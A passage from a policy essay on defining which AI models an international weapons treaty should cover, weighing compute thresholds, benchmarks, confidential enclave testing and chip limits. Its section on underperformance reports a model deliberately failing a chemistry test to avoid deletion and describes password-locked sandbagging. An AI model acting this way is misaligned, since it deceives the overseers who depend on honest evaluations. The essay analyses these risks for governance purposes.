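4. State B sends state A a verdict for each kind of weapon, stating only whether the model is above or below the danger threshold.
5. If any verdict is "above", the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. Otherwise it may release the model.

State A can check the size of the run, at least in principle, but it cannot check the tests. It could not tell whether the institute had tested a weakened copy of the model, set its danger threshold much higher than state A would, or tested honestly but badly. Heim and Koessler say that a thorough evaluation should include fine-tuning and other enhancements, to find out what the model can do at its best. An institute that only asked the model some questions could report "below" in good faith and be wrong.

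A verdict of "above" would restrict state B's own developer and give state A a hint of which attacks are now possible. State B would therefore have two reasons to report "below" whatever the tests found. This makes "above" easier to believe than "below", but "below" is the verdict that state A most needs to trust.

The filter still helps, because each state has to vouch only for the few largest models trained on its territory instead of all of them. But those few include most of the models that the other state fears, so the filter removes the need for trust mainly for models that hardly worried the other state. A threshold that is too low wastes some of a domestic regulator's staff time on harmless models, and in a treaty it also produces more verdicts that the partners cannot check and may dispute.

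Dangerous models below the threshold are a different problem, because the treaty would never require anyone to test them. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks. Specialised biological tools, for instance, generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models. The EU could deal with a small but dangerous general-purpose model by designating it. Under the treaty, state A would have to claim that state B's model is dangerous based on a test that state A refuses to share. This would cause the kind of dispute that the compute threshold was supposed to avoid.

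Rebutting a classification based on compute is also difficult when capability tests cannot be shared. In the EU, the developer presents its evidence to the Commission, which has authority over the developer and no model of its own to protect. If a state could exempt its own models on the basis of secret tests, any state could avoid the threshold. A treaty could allow rebuttal only on evidence that both sides can examine. For example, the European Commission says that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to forecast the weather or play chess is not a general-purpose model, and such evidence could show this without a weapons test. No such evidence would be enough to exempt a capable language model, so the treaty would have to classify it by compute.

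### Joint testing by allies

Allied governments can test models together instead of relying on a verdict without the evidence behind it. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, covering cyberattack, biology and software development. They had already run a similar exercise on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2025 both bodies, by then renamed, looked for weaknesses in the safeguards of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent.

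In these cases the developer gave both institutes access to the model, so each government had its own evidence and could question the other's findings. The governments were allies, and neither expected the other to use the results against it. A group of allies could therefore run the two-step scheme much as Heim and Koessler describe, using compute to select the models and then joint tests to decide the rest.

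Rivals have one partial substitute for shared tests, which is available only when a developer publishes a model's weights. Any government can then download the weights and run its own secret tests on its own computers. The American institute did this in 2025 with models from DeepSeek, without needing China's cooperation. Under a treaty, the United States could check China's verdicts on such models in the same way, though only after their release, when it is too late to withdraw them. China could not do the same with most of the leading American models, because their weights are secret. It would have to accept the American verdicts on those models unless the two sides found a workable method of confidential testing.

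### Duties that need no shared test

Much of what a treaty might require does not depend on judging what a model can do. The simplest example is notification. A state that declares every training run above 10^25 FLOP tells its rival early who is training large models and when. Heim and Koessler regard this visibility as one of the two main purposes of a compute threshold. The other is to make companies spend enough on understanding the risks. Compute alone can also trigger an inspection to confirm the size of a run, since inspectors do not need to know the model's capabilities.

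A treaty can require security against theft as soon as a training run crosses the compute threshold. States would have little reason to cheat on this duty, because the most likely thief is the rival that signed the treaty with them. Proving compliance would be harder, because inspectors would learn about a data centre's defences. Heim and Koessler would let a developer relax its security once tests show that the model is harmless. Between rivals, that would make the treaty depend again on test results that cannot be shared. The treaty could instead keep the security duty in force for as long as the model remains above the threshold, though owners of harmless models would then pay for security they don't need.

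A pause before release needs no shared test if it has a fixed length. Each developer might have to wait 90 days after training, for example, while its own government tests the model and others prepare their defences. If the pause ended only when the model passed a test, the other parties would again depend on a result they could not see. The treaty would also have to define release carefully, because a company can use a powerful model internally without selling it. The EU's AI Act raises the same question, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the Act may cover models they never release publicly.

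A treaty could require secret testing without relying on the results. Each state would have to maintain a testing institute and test every model above the threshold before release. Other states could confirm that the institute existed and perhaps that it had used each model for a minimum number of hours. They would not learn whether the tests were any good, but a government that has to test its own models is more likely to discover a danger to itself. Most governments want to keep terrorists from getting help with a nerve agent, whatever they think of their treaty partners.

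The remaining duties would stop a dangerous model by withholding it from release, restricting who may use it, or removing particular knowledge from it. Koessler and colleagues describe a scheme in which a capability threshold would trigger these measures. A treaty between rivals can impose them only if each state accepts the other's judgment of which models cross that threshold, or if the treaty uses compute as the trigger instead. Heim and Koessler generally oppose using compute to determine which safeguards a developer must adopt, but they accept that this can be justified when the threshold is so high that it affects only a few well-resourced companies. By that reasoning, a treaty could set a low compute threshold for notification, security and testing, and a much higher one above which it restricts models without waiting for a test.

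## The case for defining models by capability and keeping the tests secret

Critics of compute thresholds would define covered models by the capabilities that governments fear. If a treaty exists because some models could help people make weapons, it should cover those models, however much compute went into them. On this view, secrecy is a procedural problem, and states need a way to run a secret test and trust the result, much as nuclear states need a way to confirm that an object is a warhead without seeing its design. If states instead measure something easier, such as compute, the treaty may leave out the dangerous models.

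Critics can also argue that negotiators would need evidence from the secret tests to choose a compute threshold. If states have to solve the secrecy problem to set the threshold, they could use the same solution to define models directly by capability. Defining models by capability is harder, though, because it requires a result that both sides trust for every new model.

### Hooker's argument against compute thresholds

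*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker 2024) argues that the American and European thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk, because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. The essay concerns domestic regulation, but most of its argument would apply to a treaty.

Some of the evidence comes from small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 8 billion parameters to Falcon's 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker attributes such gains to cleaner data and better training methods and model designs, and expects a future change of design to upset any threshold based on today's models. These comparisons somewhat overstate the case because they compare parameter counts,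 not training compute, and a small model trained on a great deal of text can use as much compute as a much larger one. But the general point stands, because researchers have also measured gains in compute efficiency.

A regulator would also struggle to choose a compute threshold, since scaling laws do not reliably predict particular abilities. Hooker notes that coding ability has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. Many studies of scaling laws are based on fewer than 100 models.

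Developers can also arrange their work to avoid a threshold. For example, a developer could avoid the lower threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order by keeping biological sequence data just below half of the training data. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded that threshold by a factor of six without appearing more dangerous than earlier models. Hooker also objected that no law explained how to count FLOP. That objection is now partly out of date, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines specify much of the method. Hooker also worried that several modest models working together, or one model with access to tools and sensitive documents, can be more dangerous than training compute suggests, and the guidelines do not resolve this.

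Hooker proposes replacing fixed thresholds with ones that adjust automatically, like the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60% of median income. Each year, regulators would rank models on an index and examine the top 5% to 10%. The index would combine a better-specified FLOP count with other measures, such as general performance and, if governments worry about biological weapons, benchmarks for that danger. Regulators would rank biological models separately from general-purpose ones.

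A percentile suits a regulator that wants a steady supply of models to examine. It suits a weapons treaty less well, because it covers a fixed share of models whether or not they are dangerous. If a hundred models out of a thousand could help someone make a nerve agent, the top 5% would include at most fifty of them. Coverage would also depend on what each state declared, so a state that declared many weak models would enlarge the top 5% and could pull more of its rival's models into it. The specialised benchmarks bring back the original problem, because states keep the most informative ones secret.

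### The cost of testing every model

A definition based on capability is also expensive to apply, because someone has to test a model to find out whether the treaty covers it. In an exchange of posts in June 2026, the AI researcher Joshua Achiam criticised standards based on training FLOP, and fellow researcher Yo Shavit defended them as a protection for small developers. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from autumn 2024, makes this defence in more detail.

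If the law had no compute threshold, the article argues, every developer would have to run costly tests for dangerous capabilities, mostly on models that nobody expected to be dangerous. Large companies could afford this, but many startups could not. A threshold would limit the requirement to developers who can pay. The most capable language models have also consistently been those trained with the most compute, which suggests that new dangers will appear first in such models. Transformer therefore proposed setting the threshold just above the compute used for existing models, testing any model that crossed it, and raising it if the tests found nothing dangerous.

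That proposal assumed that existing models could not help anyone make a biological weapon. Some companies have since said they cannot rule out that their own models could, so a threshold just above the frontier would now start too high. The article also set aside the question of whether thresholds should fall as dangerous abilities spread to smaller models.

The argument about small developers is weaker for a treaty than for domestic law. Governments could pay for the tests. They could exempt companies with little revenue, as California's SB 53 does for some duties, although a government laboratory with no revenue would then also be exempt. They could also screen models with cheap public benchmarks and run the secret tests only on the strongest.

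### Public benchmarks as a substitute

Two rivals can share a public benchmark freely, so a treaty might cover every model above a certain level of general capability. It would need a single scale, because developers report results on different benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, is the most developed candidate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

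score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise as capability increases.

Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula gives GPT-4 a score of 31% and GPT-5 a score of 79%. To get these capability numbers, the team started with 1,324 real scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and had a computer find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fitted them best. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. The formula doesn't determine the zero point or the size of the units, so the team fixed them by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande,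 a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

Such an index has an advantage over compute as a treaty measure. If a developer found a way to train a model as capable as GPT-5 with a tenth of the compute, the model could fall below a compute threshold, but it would still rank alongside GPT-5 on the index. Either state could also recalculate the index from published scores.

However, the index would need more upkeep than a FLOP count. Every new batch of results changes the fit, so a model's capability score can change even when the model stays the same. The parties could prevent this by freezing the set of benchmarks, but Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months. Once the best models all score close to 100% on a benchmark, it no longer shows which is more capable, so negotiators would have to keep adding harder ones. They could at least discuss these openly.

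It is harder to tell whether general capability predicts help with weapons. The index is based on the assumption that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, that number accounts for about 71% of the variation on average. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Such differences matter more in a weapons treaty than in a general ranking, because a model trained mostly on biological data could rank low on the index and still greatly help someone design a virus. Each state could check privately how well the index predicts results on its own secret tests, but it would then have to convince its rival that the answer was right.

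A developer could easily cheat on public benchmarks with an unreleased model by submitting a copy trained to fail them. Cheating would be harder with a model on sale, because a rival could run the benchmarks itself as a customer, and the developer would have a commercial reason to let the model do well. A public index is therefore more trustworthy for models that people can already use than for a model that a government keeps to itself.

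### How confidential testing works

The second approach still uses the weapons test but keeps it secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define a mutual privacy problem as one in which each side needs something that the other wants to keep secret. In an old puzzle of the same form, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither will reveal their bank balance. They could give both balances to a machine that announces only who is richer and then erases everything.

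For AI tests, the machine could be a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure along these lines:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The tester prepares the questions and any code for analysing the answers.
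2. One party starts an enclave in a data centre. That party can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
3. The chip produces a signed set of fingerprints for the software in the enclave. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different one. Both parties compare the fingerprints with those of the software they expect before they send anything.
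4. Both parties upload their material over encrypted connections. Either may black out parts of its code. The software then confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
5. Each party reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves the run.
6. The enclave runs the test and releases the agreed result to one party or both. When it shuts down, it destroys the key to its memory.

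The signature depends on secret numbers that the chip maker burns into each chip, and anyone who obtained those numbers could forge it. The parties can check most of the remaining software by building it from its public source code and comparing fingerprints, but the lowest layers come from the chip maker, and their source code is not public. Trask and colleagues therefore describe an enclave as safe for a user who believes the chip maker and the data centre's operator will not conspire against that user.

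### What the pilots achieved

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a first trial in 2024 with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that both sides used public material in place of their secrets. Anthropic used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the institute used a published set of biology questions. The test took under two hours once the model and questions were in the enclave. Anthropic could see the institute's testing code but not its questions, and each side could veto any computation. The trial showed that a government and a company could share control of a test, though a leak would have exposed no secrets.

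Two later pilots involved real secrets on both sides. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported that they had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, without showing the prompts to Google or the weights to the testers. One pilot, with the research institute AVERI and the industry consortium MLCommons, used prompts that no model had processed before. These prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattack, hate speech and self-harm. The other pilot, with Singapore's AI safety institute, used private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

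The encryption adds less than 5% to the computation, and Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles than hardware. AVERI agreed to proceed without inspecting everything, because Gemini relied on some of Google's private code that would have taken too much work to replace. Google's own services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. The model ran on a single H100. The largest models need many chips, and linking those chips into one confidential system remains future work.

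### Confidential testing between rivals

AVERI could accept these compromises because it had little reason to think that Google would attack the enclave, but a rival government would have good reason to fear an attack. The processor, the graphics chip and the data centre in the pilot came from Intel, Nvidia and Google, all American companies. To test an American model this way, China would have to put its secret weapons test on American hardware in an American company's data centre, and trust that no American agency could force these companies to cooperate. The United States would face the same problem with Chinese chips.

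Alternatively, a neutral host could run the tests. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, includes a version in which a trusted third party receives both the model and the test and runs them without encryption. If the two states were rivals, that party would hold one state's model weights and the other's weapons questions, and would become a target for both intelligence services. Another option is to use hardware that both states have reason to trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would reveal only the final result of a test. Two states might accept such a device if they designed it together and could each take samples apart, but it would still have to be built.

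Even with a perfect enclave, the developer's state could not judge the test. The fingerprint proves that nobody changed the software, but not that the questions measure how much a model helps with weapons or that the danger threshold is fair. State A could write a test that rates almost any modern model as dangerous and use it to restrict state B's companies. The parties could reduce this risk by fixing each test's fingerprint in advance and running the same test on several published models. If a test rated an old, weak model as dangerous, state B would have grounds to object without seeing any of the questions.

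The model's answers are sensitive too. In the pilot with MLCommons, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and assessed them. If state A's experts did the same with state B's model, they would read the weapons advice that the treaty is meant to keep from spreading. Automatic grading inside the enclave would avoid this for a fixed set of questions, but uplift studies and red-teaming require people to see the model's answers and respond to them.

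State A would also need to know that it had tested the right model. An enclave can record the fingerprint of the weights it ran, but state B might keep a stronger version elsewhere. Beers and Toner mention protection against swapped models only as a feature of possible future systems. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it, so that testers could compare the tested model with the one customers use. A secret military model has no customers, so its identifier would have to come from the training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* takes this approach, combining the test with proof of how a developer trained the model. A capability-based treaty of this kind would therefore need much of the same monitoring as a compute threshold.

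### Publishing the method and withholding the questions

A state could also describe its test in enough detail for others to judge it, while keeping the dangerous parts to itself. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, which they developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A report that follows it would include:

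- the threat that the test concerns, an example question, and the scores that would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability;
- the number and type of questions, and how the testers wrote and checked the grading rules;
- the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods used to get the best performance from it;
- the average and best results, the uncertainty, and the number of runs;
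- the scores of human experts or another point of comparison;
- the overall conclusion, with any notable disagreement about it.

A rival that received such a report would learn far more than if it were told only that the result was "below". It might notice that the test had only twenty questions, or that the model refused to answer because its safeguards were on. If a detail is too hazardous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving it to an independent third party, such as an AI safety institute, which would confirm in the report that it had seen the material.

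Under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, a rival could learn the general method, the headline findings and the limitations, because these are fit for the public. It would be unlikely to belong to the trusted networks that receive the detailed methods. The Forum also reports that some experts think testers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since such a finding is less hazardous and outsiders need to be able to check it. This would help a treaty, because that is the claim a rival would most want to examine.

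STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test, and a dishonest state could fill in every item. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. An outsider could buy one of those cars and measure its exhaust, but a rival state has no such access to an unreleased model. The third-party check does not help if the third party is the testing state's own institute. Structured reports would therefore be most useful alongside a confidential test. They would let the developer's state judge a test it could not see, and the enclave would show that the software described in the report had run.

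### Models that perform below their ability

None of these methods can show that a model performed as well as it can. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests establish lower bounds on capability, never upper bounds. A model that carries out an attack in a test has that ability, but one that fails might succeed if testers prompted it differently. In one benchmark of buffer overflows, a type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5%. Another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart worked at MIRI, which favours limits on compute, but this example does not depend on their views about policy.

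Models can also underperform on purpose. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test along with a hidden note saying that the developer would delete models that scored highly. The model worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score, although nobody had told it to protect itself. The researchers set up this situation to see whether such behaviour could occur, so the result does not show how often models do this in ordinary tests.

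Other results suggest that cheating on tests may become harder to detect. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly recognised evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned that it was being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but it couldn't cheat deliberately without recognising the test.

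A developer that wanted to keep its model off the list could also train the model to answer badly whenever a question resembled a weapons test, and to answer normally for users who supplied a password. An enclave would not reveal this, because deliberately giving wrong answers changes neither the model's weights nor the testing software. Trask and colleagues suggest that an enclave could stop a model that tried to alter either, because the fingerprints would no longer match.

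The best-known remedies require closer access to the model. O'Brien recommends that independent testers be able to examine a model's internal activity and information about its training, and that developers keep its written reasoning readable. Testers can also fine-tune a model on examples of the dangerous task to bring out an ability it is hiding. Barnett and Thiergart think this can work where people have examples to train on, but not for kinds of attack that nobody has yet discovered. Each remedy makes confidential testing harder. Testers could in principle fine-tune a model inside an enclave, but they would have to develop their methods without seeing how it responded. Letting them examine the model's internal activity would reveal some of what the enclave was protecting.

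A high score on a capability test can therefore be a good reason to add a model to a treaty's list, but a low score is a much weaker reason to leave one off. A treaty that defined covered models only by capability would have to decide how to treat models that showed no dangerous capabilities in testing. If it exempted them, every developer would benefit from weak tests. If it presumed some of them to be dangerous anyway, it would need another way to identify them, using training compute or some other input that a rival could observe.

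## The case for other observable inputs

Training compute is one of several inputs that a rival might be able to observe. Other proposals would define coverage by a model's developer, the developer's chips, how it divides its computing between research and customers, or its training data. All of these criteria except training data identify companies, facilities or activities rather than individual models, so a treaty that relied on them would have to cover every model from a listed developer or facility.

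### Large developers

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace) proposes regulating large AI companies instead of particular models. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and a law could count only spending on compute.

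Proponents of regulating AI companies rather than individual models argue that rules tied to models go out of date quickly. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which improved on earlier models largely by reasoning at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do, and legislators without technical training can keep track of it.

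A definition based on companies also avoids some counting questions, such as whether repeated computation counts twice when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, or whether training ever ends for a model that keeps learning while people use it. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme, nobody has to answer these questions or decide when a modified model becomes a new one. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new capability in the models it is training, storing or running. The rules could also deal with dangers that belong to no single model, such as the theft of a training method, or dozens of small models working together as one system.

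Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote for American law, and their scheme depends on accounts that a regulator can read. A listed company could hardly hide spending on this scale. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. A state laboratory publishes no such filing. Its spending may be in a classified defence budget, and other parts of the state may supply it with chips, electricity and staff at prices that no outsider can check. Even with honest accounts, $1 billion pays for more research where salaries are lower.

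A developer could also divide its research among several firms so that each stays below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already have ways to treat firms under common control as one. Under a treaty, though, those courts might belong to the state suspected of cheating. Common control is also a poor test where the state owns much of the industry, because dozens of unrelated laboratories could count as a single developer. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that loopholes arise even within one legal system, because the rules for counting costs are as ambiguous as those for counting compute.

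A more basic difficulty is that high spending identifies the leading developers, whereas a weapons treaty needs to find every model above a certain level of danger. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that as chips get cheaper and methods improve, a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can reach it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier.

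The sample threshold would already miss some large projects. MIRI's commentary on its draft treaty, If Anyone Builds It's *Article V*, put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in mid-2025. At that price, a laboratory could buy 32,000 H100s for $1 billion and stay below the sample threshold each year by spreading the purchase over two years. Running for a year at 40% of peak speed, the chips could then train a model with about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, forty times the EU's threshold.

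### Chips and computing speed

MIRI's draft limits hardware as well as training. *Article II* (If Anyone Builds It) defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if somebody has networked them to share a task. Three standard eight-H100 servers in one building would therefore form a covered cluster. In April 2026 MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) presents this limit as a way to make secret training across many small sites harder.

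MIRI chose a limit of 16 H100s partly because very few individuals own that many, so hobbyists would not break the rule by accident. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, but MIRI thinks the parties might eventually have to reduce the limit to eight.

A rule on owning chips limits how fast an owner can compute, while a rule on training limits the total computation used to make a model. A developer with few chips can still exceed a training limit by running them for long enough. A company that used 1,000 H100s only to serve customers would have a training total of zero, but MIRI's draft would still require it to keep the chips in a monitored facility. START I similarly counted missile silos whether or not they held missiles.

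The two rules also require different evidence. Inspectors can still count chips after a training run has ended, but they cannot read the FLOP total off the finished model. But they cannot tell from a chip count which models are dangerous, and once a model's weights leave a monitored cluster, people can run it on hardware that the treaty does not cover.

A country's stock of chips would matter most if a treaty collapsed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with a large stock could start building superintelligence soon after breaking the agreement. If the parties had dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects on similar grounds to a proposed US-China deal that would pause software progress while both countries kept accumulating chips. A limit on training compute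 alone would not restrict those stocks.

Other drafts set higher limits on speed. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence at about the peak speed of 100 H100s. Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, in Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, limits the speed at which an AI system runs, so it covers inference, which a training threshold does not cover.

Aguirre's cap is meant to prevent runaway superintelligence, and it would do little to stop someone from using a model for advice on making a weapon. DeepSeek-V3 needs about two operations per token for each of its 37 billion active parameters, or 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token. At the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, it could process more than a billion tokens per second, so a weapons maker running one copy of such a model would never come near the limit.

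Better algorithms weaken a chip limit just as they weaken a training threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same control over what people could train, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would reach ordinary computers after roughly four years. Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor ordinary computers even if it were possible, which is one reason their draft restricts research into better algorithms.

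Faster chips can also make a fixed limit in FLOP/s too strict for ordinary owners, even as it becomes too loose for dangerous models. Aguirre points out that such a limit covers smaller groups of chips as each chip improves, and it could eventually cover a single one.

### Dividing compute between research and customers

A limit on large training runs leaves developers free to look for better methods. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that they would accumulate unused improvements. Rivals could steal these improvements, and progress could jump once somebody approved a large run. Lifland would therefore limit the compute used for AI research, a limit that would require developers to disclose how they use their chips.

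Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how such disclosures might work:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the person or customer responsible, and details such as the code, data or model involved.
2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit and sorts the jobs by purpose. Any job that could make models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety.
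3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of some 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for customers. It could slow down by cutting research to about a fifth and giving customers about half, so it would still earn money from its chips. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by about a year.

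Companies already make a rough version of this division. According to Downing, Anthropic's filing attributed most of its compute costs to research and development and an estimated share of less than a third to serving customers. But those figures are in dollars, and investors do not need to know whether a research project made models more capable.

The audit is the obvious obstacle for a treaty between rivals. The public would see only percentages, but the auditor would need the company's code, datasets and records of experiments, which reveal far more than a FLOP total. An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would reserve a minimum share of compute for safety research and require companies to publish nearly all of that research's code and results. Companies would then have little reason to pass off capabilities research as safety research, because competitors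 would benefit too. But a government would be unlikely to publish safety research from a weapons programme, so this would help little with secret laboratories.

Accuracy is also a problem. Larsen and Dean judge their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies under pressure would have strong reasons to mislabel research or run it on other firms' chips. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, one that reported using 15% might be using 21%, a large difference when both sides fear falling behind. Auditors would also have to rule out hidden chips, which Lifland expects to account for much of the cheating.

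A percentage cap also doesn't limit the absolute size of the research programme. Suppose a developer has chips equivalent to a million H100s and uses 15% of them for research. At 40% of peak speed, those research chips could complete a training run of more than 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the developer doubled its stock, it could double its research compute without changing the percentage. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on the total compute that companies use for internal research, which would prevent this. Either cap would delay models that could help make weapons, giving governments more time to test them, but neither would identify which models those are.

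### Biological training data

President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, combined training compute with the type of data by setting a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The compute thresholds now in force in the EU and California have no separate provision for biological data.

A definition of this kind is more closely tied to a particular weapon than one based on the other inputs, and two states could agree on it without discussing how to make that weapon. But a developer can alter the share of biological data without changing the data. Suppose a model trains on a trillion letters of DNA and 600 billion tokens of English text. If each letter of DNA counts as one token, biological data makes up about 62% of the total. If the developer uses one token for every six letters instead, the DNA comes to about 167 billion tokens, or 22% of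 the total, and the lower threshold no longer applies. A treaty would have to fix the unit of counting or set a limit on the absolute amount of biological data.

The United Nations brief lists the origin of training data among the properties that inspectors could verify now or soon. It also notes that computing hardware is easier to monitor than data because it is large, physical and impossible to copy. To confirm what went into a model, an inspector would need access to the data or some cryptographic proof about it. Even a declaration that did not include the data could be sensitive. If a military laboratory reported a large model trained mainly on virus sequences, its rival would learn something about its biological defence programme and might suspect an offensive one.

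The approach is also hard to extend to cyberattack. A treaty could set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on chemical structures, but the equivalent data for cyberattack is computer code, which developers of general-purpose models already use in large amounts. A threshold based on code would therefore either cover most leading models or miss those that combine code with a great deal of other text.

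### Comparing the inputs

The table sets the four alternatives beside training compute. The entries are judgements based on the arguments above, not measurements.

| Input | Can an outsider observe it? | Does checking it reveal secrets? | How closely does it track help with weapons? | Does algorithmic progress erode it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly. Large runs need large facilities, but the exact total comes from the developer's records | Little if inspectors confirm only the total, much more if they see code and data | Loosely | Yes, by about a factor of three a year |
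| Developer's spending | Yes for listed companies, barely for state laboratories | Budgets, possibly including defence budgets | Very loosely. It misses small specialised developers | Yes, and cheaper chips erode it further |
| Chips owned | Yes for large clusters, with more difficulty for small ones | Location and capacity of facilities | Very loosely. It shows what an owner could train | Yes, at about the same rate as training compute |
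| Division of compute | No. Auditors need internal logs | A great deal, including code and research plans | Hardly at all. It concerns the pace of research | Partly. The share keeps its meaning, but each chip-hour achieves more |
| Type of training data | No. Inspectors need the data or a proof about it | Possibly a great deal, especially about military biology | More closely for biology, poorly for cyberattack | The data type lasts, but the FLOP threshold attached to it does not |

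None of the alternatives could replace training compute, but some would make a compute threshold work better. A chip limit would help most, because a state that has accounted for all its large clusters has few places left to hide an undeclared run. A lower threshold for models trained on biological data would cover specialised models that the general threshold misses, but only if the chip limit were strict enough to cover the small clusters that can train them. Sixteen H100s at full speed reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks, so a laboratory could train a model above the biological threshold on about $500,000 worth of chips without owning a covered cluster.

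## Whether training compute can be verified

The secrecy argument for compute works only if rivals can check each other's figures. Suppose state B declares that it trained a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly below the threshold for the ban in MIRI's draft. State A would want to know how many chips state B has, where they are, and what they were computing at the time. Inspectors could already count the chips in a declared building, but they would need equipment that engineers are still developing to establish what the chips computed. Chips in an undeclared building are a harder problem, and lowering the threshold makes it worse.

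### The ceiling set by a chip count

A chip cannot run faster than its peak speed, so a chip count puts a ceiling on the amount of training that could have taken place:

maximum FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × time

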